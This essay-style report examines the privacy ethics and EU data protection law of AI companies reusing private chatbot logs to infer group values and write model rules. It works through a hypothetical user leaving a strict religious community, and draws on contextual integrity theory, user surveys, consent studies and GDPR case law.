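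The chain starts with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as a mouse click or a set of coordinates, which mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. No social norm governs them, because norms apply to things that people understand. Most of a chat is meaningful text, but a thumbs-down is close to a primitive. Once a model explains the thumbs-down, as in the method of Mondal and colleagues, a click that no privacy norm covers could become a statement about why a religious user was unhappy.

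Nissenbaum does not claim to have a full solution. She proposes that companies open such inferences to inspection, answer for the outcomes, and bear the burden of proving that they do no harm, including to people they classify wrongly, such as the devout user with a warm family. She also notes that machine learning may single out clusters of people for different treatment without naming the clusters. Inspection would be harder in those cases.

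### What users say they accept

According to contextual integrity, a change in any of the five parameters can make a flow inappropriate. The survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* tested this on 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. Men, Democrats and people with degrees made up a larger share of the sample than of the US population.

Each respondent read 30 vignettes, or short scenarios, in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations with another party. The researchers varied seven details at random: the type of recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether the respondent had agreed to the sharing or knew about it, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, and how much it would concern them,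 on scales from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

Across the 9,000 ratings, appropriateness averaged 37.6 and concern 67.3. Only details about consent, anonymity and identifying information had a statistically significant effect.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Only informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
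| Identifying information left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale. The researchers' model gives a score of about 41 to a scenario in which an American hospital receives the conversations to improve people's experience with AI, with consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information. Without those three protections, the score falls to about 34. Respondents on average considered the sharing somewhat inappropriate even with all three protections, though individual ratings varied widely.

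The study's respondents objected to not knowing, but made no detectable distinction between being asked and being told. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the one the study stresses, that people should be asked in advance.

The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, whether the chats went to a hospital or an insurance company, and whether they were used to study the risks of AI or to personalise advertising. This does not fit well with contextual integrity, or with two earlier vignette studies by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, in which Nissenbaum reports that people responded in a nuanced way to all five parameters. The researchers suggest that their respondents may have disliked any sharing of chats, or that the options offered were not the ones that matter to users. People who have to keep track of seven changing details may also rely on the simplest ones.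 The content of the chats came closest to having a significant effect. Sharing only the chats about social life and relationships scored 1.5 points lower than sharing all chats, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

None of the vignettes described a situation like Dana's, in which a company reads its own logs to write rules. They dealt with sharing conversations, although the purposes included "training future AI models" and "improving user experience with AI". In a more relevant part of the survey, respondents were fairly willing to give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers (62.9 out of 100), but much less willing to give them access to their search history (34.9) or email (16.6). They seem to accept some reuse when the information stays with the chatbot and they benefit. Respondents were not asked whether they would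 accept reuse that benefits strangers whom a company considers similar to them.

Even a survey with the right question could not settle which information flows are appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who apply contextual integrity to language models repeatedly confuse norms with other things. They examined nine papers for four features of the theory: defining privacy as appropriate flow, using norms to judge appropriateness, specifying all five parameters of a flow, and evaluating the norms ethically. Seven papers specified all the parameters, but only one adopted the definition of privacy. None tested flows against actual norms or mentioned the theory's heuristic for evaluating norms.

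Many of the papers used laws or people's stated preferences as a substitute for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Preferences are also inadequate, because a legitimate norm may require something that the people concerned dislike, such as the reporting of diseases. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu regard surveys as a starting point. The ChatGPT survey was not among the nine papers, but the criticism applies to it as well, because it measures individuals' preferences under the name "privacy norms".

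The same criticism applies to the rubrics. If several hundred users respond badly to advice about relatives, a company learns what annoyed them, but not what their communities consider right or whether a rule based on that annoyance would be fair to other members of those communities.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu advise caution about letting a language model decide which information flows are appropriate, because its answers can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. For contested norms, they recommend deliberation among groups of experts. They mention academics, government representatives and industry professionals, but not users like Dana.

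### Which context a chatbot belongs to

The heuristic begins with the settled norms of a context, but it is unclear which context Dana's chat belongs to. She was asking for advice, as she might ask a friend or a counsellor, but she was also using a commercial product, and companies routinely study how customers use their products. She might also have asked the same chatbot about a tax form an hour later.

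In a 2011 essay, Nissenbaum warned against thinking of the internet as mainly a commercial place, and argued that the norms of each context should limit what websites collect and share. Her argument would favour treating Dana's chat as personal advice, whoever provides the service. In her 2010 book, she similarly compared search engines to libraries, where librarians keep readers' records confidential, and concluded that search companies should protect people's queries in much the same way.

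In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) considers this comparison invalid. According to the theory, norms are legitimate because they developed within a particular context and serve its purposes. This justification no longer holds if an analyst applies the norms of libraries to the web. Prégent has no such objection to using the theory for virtual assistants that help doctors, because healthcare already has norms by which to judge them.

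Borrowed norms can also permit more than expected. Counsellors have to keep what clients tell them confidential, but they also learn from it. A counsellor who had helped many people leave strict communities would probably stop assuming that relatives are a source of support, and might advise colleagues to do the same. Few people would call that a breach of confidence, and a company could argue that its rule about religious minorities is no different. But the counsellor does not create a searchable file of every client's reactions, and her colleagues can ignore the advice if it doesn't suit a particular client. The company's rule would apply to everyone the model places in the category.

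Prégent's other main objection is that norms may compete within one context, and the choice between them depends on the politics and ethics of whoever makes it. In Dana's case, one analyst might say that listeners must keep a confidence, and another that providers should learn from their mistakes. Both norms are reasonable, and the first stage of the heuristic offers no way to choose between them. Prégent concludes that analysts can use contextual integrity to judge socially disruptive technologies only in retrospect.

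Nissenbaum had answered part of this in 2019. She accepted that it may be impossible to find a settled norm for a new kind of flow, and said that other theories of privacy that depend on social norms do no better. She also relaxed the heuristic so that an analyst can skip the comparison, describe the flow with the five parameters, and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This makes the theory usable for chatbots, but without a settled norm there is no prima facie violation, so the judgment depends entirely on how the analyst weighs the values.

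### Settled norms and the status quo

Because contextual integrity starts from existing norms, it is bound to be somewhat conservative. Prégent recounts an early objection from the legal scholar Lisa Austin that once a society has become used to public surveillance, the theory cannot explain what is wrong with it, because surveillance has become the norm. Similarly, if companies analyse private chats for long enough, users will come to expect it, and the practice could then pass the test it fails today.

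*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* extends this worry to the courts. It predicts that even if judges were neutral and applied the theory sincerely, they would accept more of companies' practices over time. A company that loses a case to a consumer can bring back a modified version of the practice. If the company wins, the practice may gradually become part of the social background against which judges assess the next case. The article does not claim that any other theory would do better.

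Dana's strict religious community may have a settled norm that members do not discuss family matters with outsiders. By that norm, Dana's message to the chatbot was the first inappropriate flow, and the elder who threatened her would be defending contextual integrity. The theory would be hard to accept if settled norms were its only test.

Nissenbaum gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. She acknowledges the objection that practices often become settled because they suit the powerful, and hopes the second stage of the heuristic will expose such cases. It probably would in Dana's case, since she has a strong interest in getting help and freedom of conscience includes the freedom to leave. The ordinary purposes of family and religious life do not obviously require her silence either. But the elder would describe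 the purposes of religious life differently, and Nissenbaum admits that the purposes of a context are often its most disputed feature.

### Whether better service can justify the flow

The company's best argument also comes from the second stage. Nissenbaum does not want to block every new flow, since many could be highly beneficial. If chatbots serve most people well but fail those who are leaving strict communities, refusing to learn from these failures would protect Dana's log but leave chatbots failing people in her position. If ordinary models already lean towards Western and expert tastes, as Mondal and colleagues suspected, leaving them as they are also favours some groups over others.

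People like Dana may also be hard to reach any other way, because someone secretly preparing to leave a community is unlikely to join a study about it. Dana's candour with the chatbot shows a need that a panel of volunteers might miss.

The argument supports the rule better than the way the company obtained it. An analyst should also consider less intrusive practices that could produce the same benefit. Rubric prompts need fairly few examples, so a company might need only the chats of users who had agreed to this use. It could also ask people who have already left such communities. The benefit is uncertain too, because Mondal and colleagues did not test their method on religious groups.

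The purposes of the context also matter. If people seek advice from a chatbot because they can speak freely, a practice that made them guarded would make the advice worse, just as leaks from medical records damage medicine. The evidence for this effect is limited. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 47% of respondents had discussed health with ChatGPT, about 27% had used it for mental health support and 9% had discussed religion, despite their general doubts about its privacy. However, the survey covered only ChatGPT users, so it could not measure how many people had stayed away or what users had left out.

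Nissenbaum argues that there are usually options between allowing a flow and banning it. In Dana's case, the company could limit who sees the explanations of users' reactions, let outsiders audit the inferences, and publish the rule so that devout users could object to it. These changes would address much of the objection on Dana's behalf, especially if she agreed to the use. They would do less for her brother, who gains nothing from the rule. The company does not need his letters to learn that some users cannot rely on their families, so it would struggle to justify any flow that includes the letters after the chatbot has answered Dana.

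## What consent can cover, and asking people directly

If Dana agreed to let the company learn from her chat, much of the objection to the company's rule would disappear. But her agreement would cover only her, and only what she understood when she gave it.

### What a user would need to know

Dana would need to know that a model will read her chat to infer her values as well as to answer her. She would also need to know which group the model will take her to represent, because she might welcome a rule for people leaving strict communities but object to one for everyone in a religious minority. Finally, she would need to know who will use the rubric and for how long. It could be used by one product team or by every business that builds on the model, and it may outlast the company's copy of her chat.

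A notice that the company uses data to "improve the model" answers none of this. The company would count both fixing a bug and adding a rule about how to speak to religious minorities as improvements. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and the policies often left out essential information. OpenAI spread its terms across at least six documents. The study covered training, not value inference, which is even harder to find in a general notice.

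If the company offers no choice about how it uses chats, Dana can refuse only by not using the chatbot. An opt-out counts people as agreeing unless they object, even if they never found the setting. An opt-in gives much better evidence that someone agreed, though it leaves the company with fewer chats. But "improve the model" is vague, so opting in to it doesn't show that someone agreed to have their chats used to set the model's values. A choice about training also may not cover chats used to write a rule that the company only puts in a prompt.

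Users struggle even with the choices they have. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each rated four of nine privacy controls for a hypothetical chatbot. Participants felt less protected by the training opt-out than by any other control, and far less than by the option to delete a conversation. One participant could not tell whether a chat "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", and Dana would need an answer to much the same question. Many had not considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about a way to stop it. Of those who saw the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deletion. Not having used an opt-out is weak evidence that the other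 86% were willing to have their chats used for training.

A longer notice would help only up to a point. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to understand leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one would confuse even sophisticated users. They add that companies cannot give notice of uses they have not thought of yet.

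In Dana's case, the company could not have named the group when she signed up, because a model generated the label months later. The company would have to ask her then, which would reveal that it had guessed her religion. Someone else might also see the question. Several people in the study by Kwesi and colleagues worried about relatives or friends getting into their devices. For Dana, a notification about leaving a religious community could be dangerous.

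### People who saw their inferred values

For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) showed people what a model had inferred about them from casual conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each participant chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it about 159 messages on average. The researchers told Day to chat like a good friend, and their instructions to it did not mention values. Participants also rated 57 statements from 1 to 6 in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature.

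In a long interview, participants then saw a map of the topics in their chats, answers that a model had written in their voice, and a chart of their values. The model had made the chart by filling in the questionnaire for them, using only what they had told Day.

Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map was accurate. They also rated unlabelled answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, those based on their own questionnaires 73%, and those based on random values 51%.

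The charts were less convincing. In a blind comparison, 15 participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. The model's rating matched the participant's exactly 30% of the time and was within one point 64% of the time. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses on a six-point scale would be within one point between a third and half of the time.

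The model tended to overstate how much people valued independence and understate how much they valued tradition. Its ratings for tradition matched theirs exactly only 19% of the time. A model with this bias would be poor at predicting what the devout user in Dana's case wants. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their young volunteers may have included few people with traditional values, so the bias could matter more in a wider population.

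People could not have foreseen the evidence behind some inferences. One man had told Day about a cheap but good kebab, and the model counted this as a sign that he did not care about being wealthy. Another had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. He could not have prevented this by being careful about what he typed.

When they saw the results, several participants felt both impressed and "exposed". One said that Day had seemed like a person but was "taking notes" in the background. Yet 70% of the 20 participants said they did not feel uneasy seeing their conversations analysed, while 85% were concerned about companies building value profiles. The sample is too small to generalise from, but these participants seem to have cared who did the analysis. The larger survey of ChatGPT users found no such effect.

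Yun and colleagues want value inference to be "visible, bounded, and revocable". A company could follow this advice by showing Dana its inferences and asking whether they were right. But when the model underrated one man's concern for national security, he read its explanation and decided that the model was correct. If a fluent explanation can lead people to abandon their own answers, their approval is weaker evidence than it appears. Yun and colleagues suggest also showing people the reasons against each inference, the model's uncertainty and the messages it relied on.

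Those messages may still be ambiguous. Tannenbaum points out in *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) that a new demand mid-chat could be a clarification, a reaction to the last answer or a real change of preference, and the transcript alone cannot show which. When Dana snapped that her family was the problem, she may have been correcting a fact about her own situation. To agree in advance to the company's use of that remark, she would have had to foresee that a model would take it for a preference shared by religious minorities.

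### Relatives, withdrawal and people who refuse

Dana cannot consent for her brother. Two participants in *AI and My Values* had talked to Day about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, and Yun and colleagues warn that a system can use such conversations to build value profiles of people who never opted in. Asking the brother for permission might expose the secret he is keeping, so it would be safer to leave him out. The company could record only that a user did not want to rely on relatives, and delete the reasons before they reached any other model. This would lose some accuracy, because the reasons explain when the advice is wrong, but it would protect him better than a consent form.

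Withdrawal is also difficult, because protecting people's anonymity can prevent them from taking their data back. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, gave participants the right to withdraw at any time, but stated that the researchers could not delete histories after donation because they kept no link between the person and the data.

A rubric makes withdrawal harder still. Each comparison in the method of Mondal and colleagues builds on the last, so to remove Dana's influence completely, the company would have to repeat every comparison from the first one that included her and retrain any model it had fine-tuned on the results. It could more easily delete her chat and the notes about her reactions but keep the rule, which would probably be the same without her because several hundred other chats also support it. An honest consent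 form would state at the start that deleting her data this way would not remove its effect.

A user who refuses consent may still have to live with the rubric. Barocas and Nissenbaum call a version of this problem the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A small number had told the company by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts found the typical pattern in what those women bought and looked for it in everyone else's purchases, so a customer who had kept her pregnancy to herself gained little by doing so. Refusing protects a person less as the people who consent become more representative of everyone.

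Writing a rubric requires consent from even fewer people. About a thousand examples may be enough, so a company could write a rule for millions of religious users with the consent of a tiny fraction of them. If the people who consent are not representative, refusing can leave the others worse off. Suppose that users who are leaving their communities share their chats and contented believers do not. The rule will then reflect the experience of those who are leaving, and the believers will still be subject to it despite having given up their influence over it.

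The devout user in Dana's case cannot see the rule and does not know that the assistant has classified her. Drivers who opposed a speed limit still have to obey it, but they can read it, and they had a vote for the people who set it. This difference weakens a reply a company might make, that people live under plenty of rules they never agreed to.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that consent should not be the only safeguard. They compare it with medical research, where a review board decides whether a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form. By analogy, someone would first have to decide whether a company should write rules about religious minorities at all. If so, the company could also let users switch off group rules in their own conversations, as a separate choice from whether to share their chats. This is simple when the rule is in a prompt, but users cannot switch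 off a rule that the company has trained into the only model it offers.

### Asking people what they want

A company can avoid several of these problems by asking people about values openly. In *Collective alignment*, OpenAI (2025) reported on a project with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 synthetic prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt, explained their choices, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own.

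OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the company's Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

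These participants knew they were judging how a model should behave, and none had to reveal a private crisis to do it. But their consent did not cover the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the proposals with them, so it may have misread what they meant.

The project's coverage was also limited. Participants had to be able to read English, OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants judged replies without weighing one principle against another. The project also looked for preferences shared across the whole group, and a thousand people spread over 19 countries would include few in Dana's position. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

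In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude plans interviews together with human researchers, conducts the 10- to 15-minute interviews and helps analyse the transcripts. The first 1,250 participants were professionals from crowdworking platforms, who agreed to the public release of their transcripts, which carried some risk of re-identification. Anthropic then invited Claude users to describe their vision for AI in their lives and the values and needs behind it, and told them it would use the answers to improve its models.

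An interviewer can ask about what a conversation log doesn't show. If Dana said that advice about relatives had upset her, Claude could ask whether she would want the same caution for someone who was happy in her faith. It could also ask her to leave her brother out of her answers.

However, Anthropic's supplemental privacy policy for interviews and surveys allows it to use responses to train models, combine them with other data from the person's account for aggregated analysis, and share them with selected outside researchers or journalists. Consent is only one of the legal grounds the policy lists. Participants know much more than Dana did about why the company is asking, but they still don't know whether their answers will become a rule or whom it would apply to.

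### Donated conversations

Unlike surveys and interviews, donated chats capture people at the moment they needed help, and people can still choose whether to share them. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that records volunteers' conversations with various chatbots. A banner shows when it is recording, and each chat stays on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete it before it uploads. A program then removes names, addresses and similar details, and the researchers publish the result. Users can still ask for removal, but the researchers warn that others have probably downloaded copies by then.

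This gives people far more control than an ordinary chatbot does, but it limits what can be collected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ask volunteers not to share conversations with identifying or sensitive content, which rules out Dana's. Five of the ten people in a trial used the extension's window to rate or delete some of their chats. The extension had few users when they wrote, and their collection of 2.3 million conversations also includes large existing datasets.

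Researchers who pay volunteers or recruit them directly have done better. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people donated their chat histories after giving explicit informed consent. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 consenting ChatGPT users in four countries. Collections of this size could support some rubrics, though a small religious community might contribute only a few chats.

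It is less clear how much donors differ from other people. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. But *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little difference between donors and non-donors among established ChatGPT users. The two groups had almost the same median number of conversations a day (0.252 and 0.259). That comparison leaves out people who rarely use a chatbot or avoid research studies.

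It also can't show which chats are missing. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of personal questions that people put to chatbots, asked donors for their full histories but notes that they could have left some conversations out. A donor who is typical in age, country and daily use can still delete the one conversation that would have taught the company something about leaving a religion.

### What people say and what they do

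The strongest case for using logs is that people's stated preferences differ from those their behaviour reveals. In the Interviewer test, 65% of professionals said AI mainly worked alongside them, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic warns that the two samples contained different people, and that users may rework Claude's output after a chat ends. Still, people may describe themselves as more involved than they are.

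Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested the idea more directly. They had 267 Americans make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would pick in 13 new problems. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71%. Two past choices were enough for predictions as accurate as those based on the written instructions.

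Participants' written instructions conveyed what they wanted slightly less well than their choices did, mostly because writing instructions is difficult. When a model was given the same choices and then wrote instructions, its instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves. A quarter of participants communicated better through instructions than through choices. Better questions could therefore recover much of what people fail to put into words. Those questions would have to ask about more than approval of general principles, because *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found from open-ended answers that people who all endorse truthfulness can mean conflicting things by it.

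Lotteries are also an easy case for revealed preference, because everyone sees the options and the choice has no other purpose. Conversations are less clear-cut, and what people choose in them may not be what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for substituting preferences for values, an approach it traces to economic theory. A user who keeps returning to a flattering chatbot reveals a preference for flattery, but she may still think an assistant should be honest with her.

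Even where behaviour is the better guide, a company can ask people before observing it. Ellis and Huang told participants, before they made their first choices, that an AI agent would learn from them. If a company drafted a rule from consenting users' chats, it could also show the rule to other members of the group, including some who had refused to share anything, before the assistant acted on it.

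## Data protection law on reusing conversations

Suppose Dana lives in Ireland. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects her even if the chatbot company is American. She does not break it by writing about her brother, because it exempts purely personal activity. The company is not exempt and has obligations to both of them.

No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on a company that used private chats to write rules for a model. The closest guidance covers training models on users' prompts. Much of it comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR.

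### Whether inferring norms is a new purpose

The GDPR requires companies to specify their purposes for collecting data, and in 2013 the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) similarly tells authorities to expect details about AI, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do, and the setting in which the company plans to use it. The company might therefore have trouble arguing that it has no secondary use to justify because it collected Dana's chat to provide and improve its service, and a better rule about family advice is an improvement.

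If the company had told Dana in its notice that it reads chats to infer what groups of users want and writes rules from the results, rule-writing would have been one of the original purposes, though the company would still have needed a legal basis for it. If the notice mentioned only "improve our services", the company would probably have to treat inferring norms as a further use, and either get consent or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

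### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for the company to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. Other factors may count too, and the article assigns no weights.

The company's best argument is the link between the purposes. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the case of Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. The court saw a concrete link between fixing errors and providing the service customers had signed up for. The chatbot company could argue that the bad advice Dana received was a similar error. But Digi did not have to infer anything about its customers' beliefs to repair a database, and the repair did not change how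 Digi treated one religious group.

Context includes the relationship between the person and the company. Dana was seeking help and had asked for confidentiality. She would expect the chatbot to adjust to her during the conversation, but probably not to change how it responds to strangers because of what she wrote. In discussing what people can reasonably expect, the EDPB draws much the same distinction between changes to one user's service and changes to the service for all customers.

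The nature of the data counts heavily against the company because the log contains details of a person's faith, a threat and a family secret, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data about religious belief.

The consequences are mixed. Dana may get better advice next time. But the company now has a file that explains her annoyance by her religious situation, and a leak could expose her to the elder. This factor covers only the people whose data the company reuses, so worse advice for the devout user does not count unless the company also processed her data. (The GDPR has little to offer groups as such.)

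The company has the most control over the safeguards. Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). The company could also remove mentions of relatives from the explanations of users' reactions, delete those explanations quickly, and set an aggregation threshold for every rule. The EDPB's predecessor accepted that such extra measures can partly make up for a change of purpose.

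A rubric for novice programmers would probably pass the compatibility test. Programmers expect a chatbot to get better at explaining code, the data is rarely sensitive, and a mistaken rule would do them little harm. Dana's case is much harder to defend because the context and the nature of the data weigh against it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how far safeguards would help, and Opinion 28/2024 does not cover the test.

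### Research and statistics

The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research and statistics, treating further use for either as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts safeguards such as using as little personal data as possible.

Research has a broad meaning here that includes technological development and privately funded work, according to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the GDPR. Mondal and colleagues would have a good claim to the exception because they tested a method and published their results, including the failures. A product team that ran the same code to write a rule for its chatbot would have a much weaker claim. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that research in this sense must aim to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests.

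Many AI companies do both research and product development. If a company publishes a paper about a rubric and then adds the rubric to its product, the research exception may cover the study, but the company would have to justify the product use separately. The European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research as part of a wider reform, but member states appeared to have dropped it from their first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

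Another recital rules out many uses of the exception for statistics, which may look more promising because a group norm describes many people at once. Under that recital, statistical results should not support measures or decisions about any particular person. Counting how many chats mention religion would satisfy this condition, but giving the devout user a cautious answer because the chatbot has guessed her religion probably would not. A rule that applied to every user in the same way would be harder to classify.

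### Legitimate interests

Even if the reuse is compatible with the original purpose, the company still needs a legal basis for it. The company must store Dana's message and answer it to perform its contract with her, but it does not need to write rules for strangers to do so. EDPB guidelines from 2019 say that a contract is generally not an appropriate legal basis for using data to improve a service. This leaves legitimate interests and consent as the realistic options.

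Companies already rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. In 2023 the national authorities investigating ChatGPT set up a taskforce. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the taskforce's report as the European Data Protection Board's first official document on the GDPR and AI. The taskforce treated training on prompts as a separate stage with its own legal questions. According to the law firm Ashurst, OpenAI cited legitimate interests for using people's prompts and uploaded files. The taskforce did not decide whether this was lawful. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, it said users must be "clearly and demonstrably informed" about the use, even if they can opt out.

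That report, from May 2024, gave only preliminary views. Opinion 28/2024 followed in December and set out a fuller test in three steps.

The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB mentions developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example. An interest in stopping the assistant from referring people who leave strict communities to hostile relatives would probably qualify, but "understanding our users' values" might be too vague.

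The processing must also be necessary, so the company has to show that it would work and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. The company could argue that a study of volunteers or a rubric guessed by a model would not work as well as its logs. Even so, it would struggle to explain why it read millions of chats when about a thousand might be enough, or why it kept the part about the brother's letters.

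The last step is a balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the logs. The company may count benefits to those people, including better access to help, and its direct relationship with users, which makes them easier to inform. The sensitivity of Dana's chat and her interest in controlling it count against the company. The EDPB also notes that indiscriminate data collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves, though its example is web scraping.

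Much depends on what Dana could reasonably expect. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, because the processing was extensive, it had a significant impact on users, and they could not reasonably expect it. Meta had combined data from its own services with data from other websites and apps, so a chatbot company could argue that reading its own logs is less intrusive. The EDPB says a line in a privacy policy would not be enough to show that users expect the practice.

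A company might cite the survey in which ChatGPT users doubted that their chats would stay private, but this is limited evidence that they expect their chats to be used to set a model's values, because they may have had other kinds of reuse in mind. An authority can also ask what people should reasonably have to expect, and a survey can't establish that.

If people's interests and rights outweigh the company's interests, the company can add protections. The EDPB suggests replacing personal details with fake ones, waiting between collecting and using data so people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra protection.

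One court has since accepted legitimate interests as a basis for AI training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, ruling in urgent proceedings, refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Because anyone could already read those posts, the decision helps a company that trains on public material much more than one that analyses private requests for help.

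### Comparison with consent

Consent avoids the compatibility test, but it must be freely given, specific and informed. Dana would have to take an active step to agree, and the company could not require her to accept unrelated uses in order to have an ordinary chat. The GDPR requires explicit consent for religious data.

| Question | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must the company show? | A real interest, necessity and a favourable balance | That Dana freely agreed to this specific use |
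| What happens if Dana does nothing? | The company may use her chat if it passes the test | The company may not use her chat |
| What if she changes her mind? | She can object, but the company may have compelling grounds to continue | She can withdraw at any time, but earlier use remains lawful |
| Does it cover her religious data? | No, the company also needs a specific exception | Yes |
| Does it cover her brother? | The company must weigh his interests separately | No |

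Relying on legitimate interests instead of consent would give the company a larger and perhaps more representative collection of chats, because people who never change their settings would remain in it. This is a serious argument when the aim is to learn what a whole group wants. It is also uncomfortable, because any improvement in the sample comes from including people who would not have volunteered.

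### Sensitive data and inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals certain facts about a person, including religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and data the person has manifestly made public, but not legitimate interests, so a company that passed the three-step test could still break the law by analysing Dana's chat.

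The prohibition also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish information about their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that the name counted as sensitive data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies were health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else.

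These rulings matter for norm inference because a model can infer a user's religion from ordinary requests, such as questions about gelatine or Friday evenings. A company could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that the user had never stated their religion.

In the Meta case, the court added that the prohibition applies even when the inference is wrong and the company was not trying to learn anything sensitive. Article 9 could therefore apply twice to the company in Dana's case, first when it labels her chat and again when the chatbot guesses, even wrongly, that the devout user belongs to a religious minority.

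The company could avoid the second problem with a different rule, under which the assistant asks every user whether their family is supportive before suggesting that they turn to relatives. This would help people like Dana without requiring the assistant to guess anyone's religion. The company would still need a lawful way to learn from her chat.

The court also said in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, Article 9's prohibition can apply to the whole set. Applied strictly, the prohibition could therefore cover any large sample of chats, since every such sample will contain some sensitive data. A company could filter out the sensitive messages, but the filter would have to process them first. Removing them all would also leave the company unable to notice that it was failing religious users.

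This is a real drawback, and a company might argue that the law should allow it to look for bias against religious groups. The EDPB recognises that AI developers may need personal data to avoid bias and error, if they specifically identify this purpose and other data would not serve it. That helps a company justify how much data it uses, but does not create an exception to Article 9.

### Notice, objections and impact assessments

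A company that wants to reuse data for a new purpose has to tell people before it starts. Whatever legal basis it relies on, it should explain to Dana what the new purpose is and how she can exercise her rights, in terms she can understand without a technical background.

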